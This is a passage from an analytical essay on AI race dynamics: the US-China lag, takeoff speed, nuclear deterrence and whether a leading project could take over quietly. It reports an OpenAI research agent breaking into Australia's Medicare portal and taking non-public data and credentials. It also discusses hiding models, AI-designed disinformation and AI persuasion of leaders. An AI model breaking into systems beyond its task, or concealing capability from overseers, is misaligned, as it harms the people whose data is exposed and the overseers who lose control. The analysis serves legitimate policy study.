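Part of the disagreement comes from private tests, which developers cannot prepare for. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but on CAISI's unpublished software test DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because outside companies that host open models may run them badly and lower their scores. This is unlikely to explain CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on servers it controlled and first reproduced one of the developer's own results.

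All of these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, so they are weak evidence of how long the follower will need to reach the current frontier. yaroslavvb points out that GLM-5.2 scored 51, the level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, when the best closed model had already scored 60. The difference mattered in 2026 because two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before those jumps, and AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

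Later evidence suggests that they did not do so quickly. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that this new model from the Chinese company Moonshot performed significantly below the latest frontier models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a six-to-seven-month lag on hacking for GLM-5.2's successor. The narrowing that AISI measured may have been temporary, though Epoch's index and AISI's tasks are different tests.

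Chinese state media give a very different impression. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites 2.7 percent, from Stanford University's AI Index. The Stanford figure comes from ratings based on people's votes between two models' answers, where the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. On an Elo-type scale, a 39-point gap means that people prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. The 2.7 percent figure itself means little, for the same reason as in Ord's chess example, and a preference between two chat answers is almost no evidence of who could run a harder cyberattack.

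The best-supported estimate is that China's released models trail American ones by six to eight months, but governments may act on a different number. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She finds that Americans keep describing China as catching up or winning, although evaluations over the past year consistently show it behind. If American officials can misjudge a gap that their own government measures, Chinese officials can too.

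### How fast is capability growing?

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, the figure Globaia gives. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long.

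METR's tasks come mostly from software work, so the trend may not hold for running a factory or planning a war. The test is also running out of difficult tasks, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the present set. The strongest models reached that limit in the spring of 2026, so the test could miss a further acceleration just as it became important to outsiders.

The Epoch index covers more kinds of work and shows steadier progress. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress sped up once and then held its new pace. A straight line on this index doesn't mean the models' practical abilities grow by equal amounts each year, since task horizons doubled repeatedly over the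 same period.

If AI systems were already strongly speeding up their own development, we would expect the line to bend upwards, and it has not clearly done so. This is only weak evidence against such feedback, because the index cannot separate the work of AI researchers from everything else that drives progress, such as computing power, which Globaia says grows fivefold each year. If ideas were getting harder to find, a steady trend could also hide some help from AI.

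The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say in *Against racing to AGI* that a key uncertainty is whether the gains from AI-designed algorithms will shrink at each step. They add that diminishing returns to computing power and data would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it.

None of these trends measures takeoff speed directly, because they track progress toward human-level AI, and takeoff begins after that point. But Bostrom compares the size of a lead with the length of the takeoff, and by that comparison a project six months ahead of its rival would complete a takeoff of a few weeks before the rival began its own. If takeoff lasted five years, both projects would be going through it at the same time for most of that period.

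### Chips and unreleased models

The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This seems to imply a lead much larger than six or seven months. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this advantage would give the United States a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models.

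Equal steps in capability require equal multiples of computing power, which is why the lead from a sixteenfold advantage in computing power may seem small, even at 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so if those are worth 13 months, each is worth a little over three. American laboratories that gave up half of their computing power would lose only one doubling, or a little over three months of the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this relationship to argue that limits on American computing power would reduce the lead by less than people expect.

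National totals also overstate the advantage of any single project. Suppose four American laboratories shared their country's computing power equally, while China pooled all of its computing power in one project. Each American laboratory would have four times as much as the Chinese project. That is two doublings, worth about six and a half months on the same estimate. A nationalised American project would restore the full ratio, so a government takeover could widen the lead just by pooling computing power, without any new ideas.

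American export controls are meant to preserve America's lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Chinese developers have ways around them. ChinaTalk mentions smuggling, and Heffernan describes accusations, which the Chinese embassy called entirely unfounded, that Moonshot trained partly on restricted chips in third countries such as Thailand. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

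A leader can also protect its position by withholding its best models. In an example from ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories gain about six months of progress by following American ones. If the Americans delay every release by an extra six months, their rivals lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap may hardly change. Outsiders comparing public models would still see the gap shrink at first. The leader could also use its unreleased models to automate more of its own research, so the true gap could grow while the public one shrinks.

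### Copying the leader

The same article compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists riding in a leader's slipstream. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if it couldn't follow the United States in this way.

The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Heffernan credits distillation with recovering about half of the 13-month lead that the difference in computing power would otherwise produce. ChinaTalk attributes the recovery to a wider range of channels. A follower can adopt methods the leader has already shown to work, buy similar training data more cheaply, read about promising techniques in blog posts, or pick up ideas from researchers who talk at parties. If distillation accounts for most of the recovery, a laboratory could nearly double its lead by detecting and blocking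 the accounts that rivals use to copy its answers, but this would achieve much less if the other channels matter more.

Some of these channels exist only because the contest is still fairly relaxed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no all-out race was under way, noting that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries and that many frontier models had open weights. They also expect a race to make developers more secretive. A serious bid for dominance could therefore widen the lead by ending publication and the movement of staff. If it did, the present gap would be a poor guide to the gap during a takeoff.

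Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive strategic advantage probably requires a leader to be many steps ahead in capability, rather than one, and they doubt a leader could keep that distance while rivals can steal its model weights. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security. Only level five is enough to stop the highest-priority operations of a well-resourced state, and companies are very unlikely to reach even level four with a few months of quick fixes. A rival state could therefore steal the leader's model and close the gap, if it was skilled enough to use and improve the model.

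The thief would also need computers to run the model, but running a small number of copies would be fairly easy. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, which is roughly what a thief would do with stolen weights. AISI paid about $85 for one attempt at its simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6, using up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so a thousand attempts would cost $85,000. A thief might run the model less efficiently than its developer, and an unreleased model might be far larger, but a state could afford a hundred times as much. A shortage of chips would therefore barely limit a thief who wanted the model for espionage or cyberattacks.

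The gap in computing power would matter much more if both sides were using AI systems as a workforce. With a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, the thief could run about a sixteenth as many copies at the same speed, and it would have to take those chips away from training its own models. Both sides would have the same model on the day of the theft, but the leader would have many more copies working on the next one. It would also have data and training methods that the thief could not get from the weights alone, so the thief would probably have to steal again to keep up.

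Repeated theft works less well the faster the leader replaces its models. If each generation takes a year and a theft takes three months, the thief has the leader's current model for nine months out of twelve. If each generation takes a month, the stolen model is three generations old when it arrives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that AI might help companies secure their systems well enough to prevent theft. Their argument is therefore strongest for a slow takeoff in which the thief has plenty of computing power, and weakest for a fast takeoff in which the leader owns most of the chips.

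## How far ahead must a project be before rivals cannot resist it?

The lead a project needs depends on how long it takes to turn an advantage in AI into a military advantage, and on how well its rivals can defend themselves. The project's AI systems first have to discover something of military use, such as a better sensor or a flaw in an enemy's software. Engineers then have to turn the discovery into a working weapon, factories have to produce enough of it, and armed forces have to learn to use it. Software attacks are the quickest route because they skip most of the production step.

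Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, gives the atomic bomb as an example of the delay. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb did not explode until July 1945. Rivals can use such a delay to develop a counter to the new weapon, and Wu says that developing a counter usually takes less time than achieving dominance.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would remove these delays. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), he imagines an AI system with a brilliant plan for drone swarms. People would still have to set up the factories and fit the drones into an army, which involves thousands of small decisions by people who want and know different things. This obstacle would shrink if AI systems also ran the factories and the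 army, but the leader would first have to hand over control of both.

### The case that a modest lead is enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to advance military technology as much in less than a decade as it advanced in the whole twentieth century.

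Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons, sensors and tank sights.

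Like Kokotajlo, he relies on faster progress to make a short lead worth decades. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a lead of two to three years would match the 20-to-30-year gap in the Gulf War. The American lead over China is about seven months, which would match that gap only if military technology advanced 34 to 51 times as fast as usual.

Aschenbrenner also considers a shorter route, in which a fast intelligence explosion could take AI from roughly human level to substantially superhuman in a few months. The leader might then need to build very little, because its AI could shut down militaries with older technology by hacking them, or guide a few drones to threaten enemy leaders.

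The Gulf War is weak evidence for either route. The coalition was ahead in weapons that it had already built, tested and shipped to the region, whereas a project that reaches superintelligence first is ahead in research. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner recognises the nuclear problem and thinks a couple of years' lead would be enough to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it could use them.

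### Why nuclear weapons raise the bar

Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon argues that relative strength therefore matters much less than it used to. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. He compares earlier conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome.

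If he is right, even a hundredfold lead in capability wouldn't by itself allow a project to dominate a nuclear power. The leader would have to remove the rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after an attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) lists this as one condition for a decisive military advantage.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who spoke alongside Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, describes three ways an attacker could stop a rival from retaliating. It could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications the rival's leaders need to order a launch, build defences that stop the missiles, or combine these methods.

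### Submarines and mobile missiles

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, perhaps with underwater drones on constant patrol. Winter-Levy thinks this would take a huge number of drones, some in hostile waters, and that rivals could jam the sensors or use decoys that sound like submarines. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be disastrous. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

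Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident. He thinks a leader with cheap AI engineering could afford large constellations of radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, and better underwater drones to follow them. But Fearon passes on a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could move their missile submarines to large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

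A country's nuclear deterrent can be temporarily weak even without a rival having superintelligence. Winter-Levy says the American navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never got close to being able to destroy its whole deterrent.

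Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, and AI may be better suited to finding those. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. AI could search this data for launchers and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to strike. But countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentions nets over roads, decoy vehicles and moving at night or under cloud, and Winter-Levy adds that the trucks could drive faster. A rival could do all this without good AI, but it would need to know that it had to, and software that gets more out of existing data is much harder to notice than new sensors spread across an ocean.

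### Missile defence

A leader with good missile defences could miss a few weapons in its first strike and intercept them after launch. But interception is difficult because missiles fly between the United States and Russia or China in about half an hour, at 20 times the speed of sound, and can release decoys along with the real warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but certainly not Russia's.

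Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defence. In his example, a rival's missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. The rival has the advantage because the defender has to spend ten times as much. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, the defender would have the advantage, spending a tenth as much as the rival.

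That example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold reduction in the cost of military hardware by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the rival could still add decoys for much less.

Even a tenfold reduction in costs is ambitious. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending and production is the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by about two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that this isn't impossible, because production includes plenty of office work and many components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. But he says his forecast doesn't depend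 on better robots, and without them such savings look hard to achieve.

A perfect missile shield would still leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon mentions underwater vehicles and devices smuggled into the country in advance, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields.

### Command systems

An attacker could instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy regards cyberattacks on command systems as the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, but also the most uncertain, because hardly anyone outside these systems knows how vulnerable they are. The American command network consists of more than 150 separate systems. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them.

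Fearon expects states to respond to better hacking by isolating their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Some states also have arrangements for retaliating after their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may contain instructions for doing so, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to launch a response automatically. A successful cyberattack might therefore only delay retaliation, though even a delay would give the attacker more time to find the remaining weapons.

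### How certain would the leader have to be?

If a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the leader has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the leader has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. If each launcher has one missile, and missile defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one that survives, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 90 percent. The strongest part of Pimpale's case is that two imperfect systems can achieve much more together than either could alone.

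The remaining 10 percent chance of losing at least one city is a large risk, and the real risk is probably higher because the failures wouldn't be independent. A decoy that fools the search software in one place may fool it everywhere. Fearon emphasises that the leader also couldn't rehearse the attack on the real targets. He doesn't see how anyone could reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply trust an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

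How much risk is acceptable depends on who is deciding. Most academic theorists think destroying 90 percent of an arsenal is of little use, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. Winter-Levy says American policy has long given more weight to limiting the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. In the comments on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, a reader points out that an AI system with copies and backups might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if it could rebuild from what remained. The post's author agrees that anyone who cares less about such losses needs a smaller lead. A superintelligence acting for itself could therefore need a much smaller lead than a democratic government using the same technology.

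All these judgements assume that humans can tell what superintelligence could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon replies to such arguments that no policy can protect us, and there is nothing left to discuss, if we may imagine any ability the laws of physics allow. He prefers to look for limits. For example, no intelligence can predict a coin toss in a private room without detailed information about the toss, so a general who uses one to choose a plan can keep the choice unpredictable at least until the order goes out.

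Fearon grants that his argument would fail if AI could reliably control the minds of the people in charge. According to the forum post, AI persuasion is likely to be very effective against an ordinary person, but less so against leaders who have their own AI advisers. How well those advisers protect a rival's leaders therefore depends partly on how far behind the rival's AI is.

### Experiments take time

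A leader may need to run physical experiments to develop the weapons it needs, and Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that intelligence can't make such experiments run faster. In his simulation, an agent looks for improvements by testing ideas one at a time, and in most scenarios most of the ideas are useless. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available idea rather than a random one. If a share r of the ideas would work, each test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)r.

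A more intelligent agent wastes fewer tests, but each test takes as long as before. If two agents have β values of 1 and 0.1, the smarter one can be at most ten times as fast. Physical experiments might take 100 times as long as digital ones, and when tests were slowed by that much, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

Luuk derives a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff to produce new physical technology. If most ideas work, ordinary researchers will also find them quickly, so superintelligence adds little. In his simulation of this case, the superintelligent agent was 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. When three-quarters of the ideas were useless, it was 7.5 times as fast, but almost entirely because the ordinary agent slowed down. The superintelligent agent took 13 steps, compared with 12 in the first case. A large advantage over humans therefore doesn't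 guarantee rapid progress in calendar time.

The model shows how a bottleneck would work but not how severe it would be, because the tenfold limit depends on setting the weaker agent's value at 0.1. A smaller value would allow a much larger speed-up, and a rich project could also run many laboratories in parallel. Luuk accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the bottleneck because tests can run at the speed of computers, so his argument hardly applies to hacking. It applies more strongly to a missile defence system, where somebody has to build and fly the interceptors.

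Slow approvals are a bottleneck too. When Luuk added mandatory authorisation to the digital scenario, the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. A cautious military that insisted on approving each stage could therefore lose much of the benefit of better AI.

### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

A leader that couldn't disarm its rivals might still become so productive that their opposition stopped mattering. Once robots can do physical work, they can build factories that make more robots. Aschenbrenner calls this an industrial explosion and finds it plausible that the economy would grow by tens of percent a year. Within a decade at most, he says, the leader's economy would dwarf its rivals' economies and could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

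A private project would start very small. In his comments on Grace's notes, Christiano observed that a thousandfold increase in a project's resources would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and a ten-thousandfold increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output. For example, a project that produces $1 billion a year would produce $1 trillion if it grew a thousandfold and $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output, if it grew ten-thousandfold. A company that started at $50 billion a year would need to grow only 200-fold to produce a tenth of world output.

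Christiano suggests that if AI research suddenly became the world's most important resource, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources by the old valuation might have 90 percent by the new one. He thinks this is fairly unlikely, and that it would matter much less if the change were slow, since others would have time to respond.

A state begins much closer to dominance. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would match everyone else combined if its economy tripled while the others stood still. If it grew by 30 percent a year and they grew by 3 percent, it would match their combined output in a little under five years.

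But nuclear weapons limit what the leader could do with that wealth. At the same growth rates, a country would take about 30 years to become a thousand times as rich as a rival that started equal. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together already have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, and they still struggle to make North Korea do anything it strongly opposes.

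*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a leader could outlast a nuclear rival without defeating it. The leader could extract one small concession after another, none of them worth a nuclear war, while its economy pulled further ahead. The post's historical example is the Soviet Union, which collapsed partly because of the cost of its arms race with the United States, even though nobody had defeated its army. But the leader couldn't be sure which demand would provoke a nuclear response.

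According to the post, a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a state time, which helps only if the state can use it. China could use it to develop its own AI and strengthen its nuclear forces, so the United States probably couldn't undermine China's deterrent even after winning the AI race. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it would gradually lose everything except the power to threaten nuclear war. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome, and countries without nuclear weapons wouldn't have this delay at all.

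A leader might dominate the world economy and most other governments without forming a singleton if one hostile state could destroy the leader's cities. The lead needed to form a singleton therefore depends on the rival that is hardest to disarm.

### How the threshold changes a fast takeoff

Fast takeoff makes a lead decisive only if the leader can turn it into power before others adapt. Winter-Levy expects dangerous windows to open whenever AI progress produces a military advantage faster than threatened states respond. A fast takeoff makes these windows more likely, but they could also open during a slow one if a government took years to notice the threat or agree on a response.

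Suppose the software takeoff lasts three weeks, and the leader then needs three years to build enough sensors and interceptors to disarm its rival. The American government estimates that its planned Golden Dome missile shield will also take three years, which the forum post calls optimistic. The rival would see factories, launches and new fleets long before they were ready. It could use that time to build decoys, extra missiles or its own AI, although a leader that could produce weapons much more cheaply might still outbuild it.

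A follower six months behind might also reach superintelligence during those three years. If each side's robot industry then doubled every year, the leader would have only about 1.4 times as much industrial capacity as the follower. During the software takeoff, the same six months might have given the leader an overwhelming advantage. A high threshold therefore makes a short lead matter far less, because the outcome depends on how fast factories grow, which is much slower than software progress.

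The leader could try to prevent this by using its AI to attack the follower's project before building anything else. Hacking needs no new factories, and a successful attack on data centres could extend a six-month lead to several years. But the follower could still retaliate with its nuclear weapons, and the leader would have to hope that its rival wouldn't start a nuclear war over the loss of an AI programme.

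If hacking or persuasion could also disable the deterrent, the project would need no construction phase. The contest could end within the few weeks of the takeoff, and the rival could rely only on measures it had already taken, such as isolating its command systems and dispersing its missiles.

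## Could a fast leader consolidate before rivals noticed?

If a takeoff could settle the contest in a few weeks, rivals might not recognize the threat until they could no longer resist it. Whether this could happen depends on how long the leader stays vulnerable and how long its rivals take to notice and respond.

### The case for a quiet takeover

When takeoff begins, a leading laboratory probably already has the data centres, chips and electricity it needs, so it only has to change the work its machines do. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that runs without people, unlike today's AI-assisted research. The article responds to Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. It argues that a state with recursion could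 expand its research enough to gain an overwhelming advantage shortly after machine-speed research began.

The leader would also need to hide very little. The essay *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable* observes that the B-2 bomber depends on electricity and jet engines, yet the American government can leave early steps such as electricity production open and protect only the last few. The essay uses this to argue against nationalising AI, but the same approach would suit a secretive laboratory. It could run its data centres openly, keep selling its older models, and conceal only its newest model and the method behind it.

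A wide lead makes it easier to consolidate before rivals notice, because a laboratory six months ahead can delay its releases by six months and still look level with its nearest competitor. A close follower is harder to fool, because its own unreleased models give it a fair idea of what the leader can do.

### The timing condition

A rival can contest the takeover only if the window for interference is longer than the total time the rival needs to detect the first recognisable sign of a decisive lead, choose a response, and carry it out.

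A faster takeoff shortens W but has much less effect on D, C and A, because spies, cabinets and armed forces don't automatically work faster when a foreign laboratory does.

In an invented example, a rival needs three months to detect the sign, two to decide and one to act, for a total of six months.

In the first timeline, takeoff lasts three weeks. A laboratory fully automates its research on day 0, which is the first sign anyone could recognise, and by day 21 its AI can defeat any outside interference. The rival is still collecting reports at that point. Even if it halved all its delays, it would be more than two months late. To act in time, it would have to prepare before the takeoff, perhaps with an informant who reports within five days, a plan its leaders can approve in two days, and a response that takes a week. It would then finish on day 14.

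In the second timeline, takeoff lasts four years. The first sign appears after one year, so the window is three years, and the same unprepared rival finishes with two and a half years to spare. It has time to check the first report, consult its allies and try mild measures before harsh ones.

The table adds two variations.

| Illustrative case | Window | Time the rival needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
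| Three-week takeoff, unprepared rival | 3 weeks | 6 months | Too late |
| Three-week takeoff, prepared rival | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | In time, by one week |
| Three-week takeoff, then three years of building weapons | About 3 years | 6 months | In time |
| Four-year takeoff, first sign after one year | 3 years | 6 months | In time |
| Four-year takeoff, first sign four months before the end | 4 months | 6 months | Too late |

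A fast takeoff therefore isn't enough for a leader to consolidate unnoticed. If the leader still has to build interceptors and sensors, its rivals have time to notice and respond.

A slow takeoff doesn't guarantee rivals a long window to respond either. In the growth model with a feedback strength of 1, a leader that is four months ahead is only twice as capable as its follower when four months of the takeoff remain. A rival that isn't alarmed until the gap is twofold therefore has only four months to respond, even if the takeoff has already lasted years.

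### Would governments be watching?

*Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes at length a passage in which Bostrom discusses this question. When Bostrom wrote it, intelligence agencies didn't appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, but he expected them to start once prestigious scientists commonly believed that superintelligence might be near.

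Bostrom thought agencies could track the leading project fairly easily, since they might only have to watch the few projects with the most resources. Stopping all unauthorised work would be much harder, because AI research required only a personal computer, and people could do some of the theory with pen and paper. Grace's notes also include his warning that authorities might overlook the danger if firms and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous. Carrigan considers the passage politically naive, especially its assumption that technology firms aren't already part of the national security system.

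The personal computer is the most dated part of Bostrom's account. A cutting-edge AI now takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "Isn't this handing too much power to governments?"). *The Manhattan Trap* adds that a foreign power could also monitor supply chains and researchers' activity, and concludes that the United States probably couldn't get near superintelligence without China realising.

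That conclusion is too strong. These signs would show China that a large project exists, but they might not show how far it has got.

### Visible buildings, invisible progress

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines a weakness in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. MAIM relies on states to notice such a bid, mainly by watching computing power, chips and data centres. But a better algorithm, a new model architecture or a way to learn from less data could matter just as much, and rivals could miss these advances because none requires a new building.

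Most signs that outsiders can observe also have ordinary explanations. A new data centre may be for paying customers. If a laboratory stops hiring, AI may have taken over its research, or it may be short of money. Researchers who suddenly stop publishing may be protecting a breakthrough or an ordinary trade secret. A released product shows the least that a laboratory can do, but the laboratory may have a better model in-house.

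A laboratory could also speed up its research without buying anything. Raising the share of its chips used for research from a quarter to three-quarters would triple its computing power for research. Customers might notice slower service or higher prices, so it would help a rival's analysts to watch those too. They still couldn't tell from outside how much of the research was done by AI alone.

An AI Frontiers article gives the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 as an example of a surprise. The model had cost considerably less than American frontier models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, according to a Cipher Brief report quoted in the article. American agencies had probably been following Chinese AI for a decade. However, R1 didn't give China the lead, so the agencies may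 have missed it partly because they were looking for something more threatening. But a breakthrough that its developer kept secret would be harder to spot.

Monitoring is harder because at least a dozen laboratories in the United States develop frontier models. Bostrom's shortcut of watching only the best-resourced projects saves less effort when the leading project changes every few weeks.

China may currently find it easier to monitor American progress than the reverse. AI Frontiers describes security at American laboratories as shockingly lax, while Chinese firms have close ties to their government and are probably much harder to infiltrate. But Chinese firms increasingly publish their models, which makes their progress easier to follow. If they stopped publishing, a leading Chinese firm could probably hide its progress better than a leading American one, but American laboratories are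 currently ahead.

*The Manhattan Trap* describes a dilemma that foreign spying creates for the leader. Rivals can use what their spies steal to keep up, but they may turn to force if the spying fails. The leader could therefore consolidate quietly only if the spies failed without alarming the governments that sent them. It might try disinformation that makes its AI look weaker than it is, and AI Frontiers suggests that advanced AI could help design the campaign.

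Even a government with good intelligence may not know how to respond to it. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, the red lines meant to trigger sabotage are unclear and nobody can monitor them. A government that hasn't agreed in advance on how much progress is too much would have to decide after the first warning, which adds to C.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

A break-in at an Australian government website left a rare record of how slowly news can travel from a laboratory to a government. An AI agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

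| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
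| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

A three-week takeoff could have finished almost four times between the OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare system and OpenAI's email about it. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government didn't discover the breach itself, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why its systems had missed it. After OpenAI told the agency directly, the news still took nine days to reach Albanese's office.

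The first notice was also incomplete. In the email, OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A government that reacted to the first account would have underestimated what happened.

The model was experimental, and OpenAI never intended to release it. Separately, OpenAI said it was holding back a version of its advanced Astra model after that version failed safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Most of the public knows about these two models only because OpenAI chose to talk about them. A rival government could see the Astra announcement as responsible caution or as a cover story for keeping a powerful model in-house.

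OpenAI can shorten these delays when it tries. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The week before, OpenAI had notified the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. OpenAI also told the hearing that it would support mandatory disclosure of incidents. Such a rule might speed up news of break-ins, but it might not cover a research breakthrough that harmed nobody.

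These cases don't show how long an intelligence service would take to learn of a decisive lead. Services Australia runs welfare programmes and wasn't responsible for monitoring OpenAI. A foreign spy agency could have read the company's internal records in August and kept quiet. The Medicare breach was also a far smaller event than a sudden jump in capability, which would probably cause more excitement inside a laboratory and more leaks. But OpenAI eventually reported the breach, and a project trying to take over the world would have every reason to hide its lead.

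### False alarms

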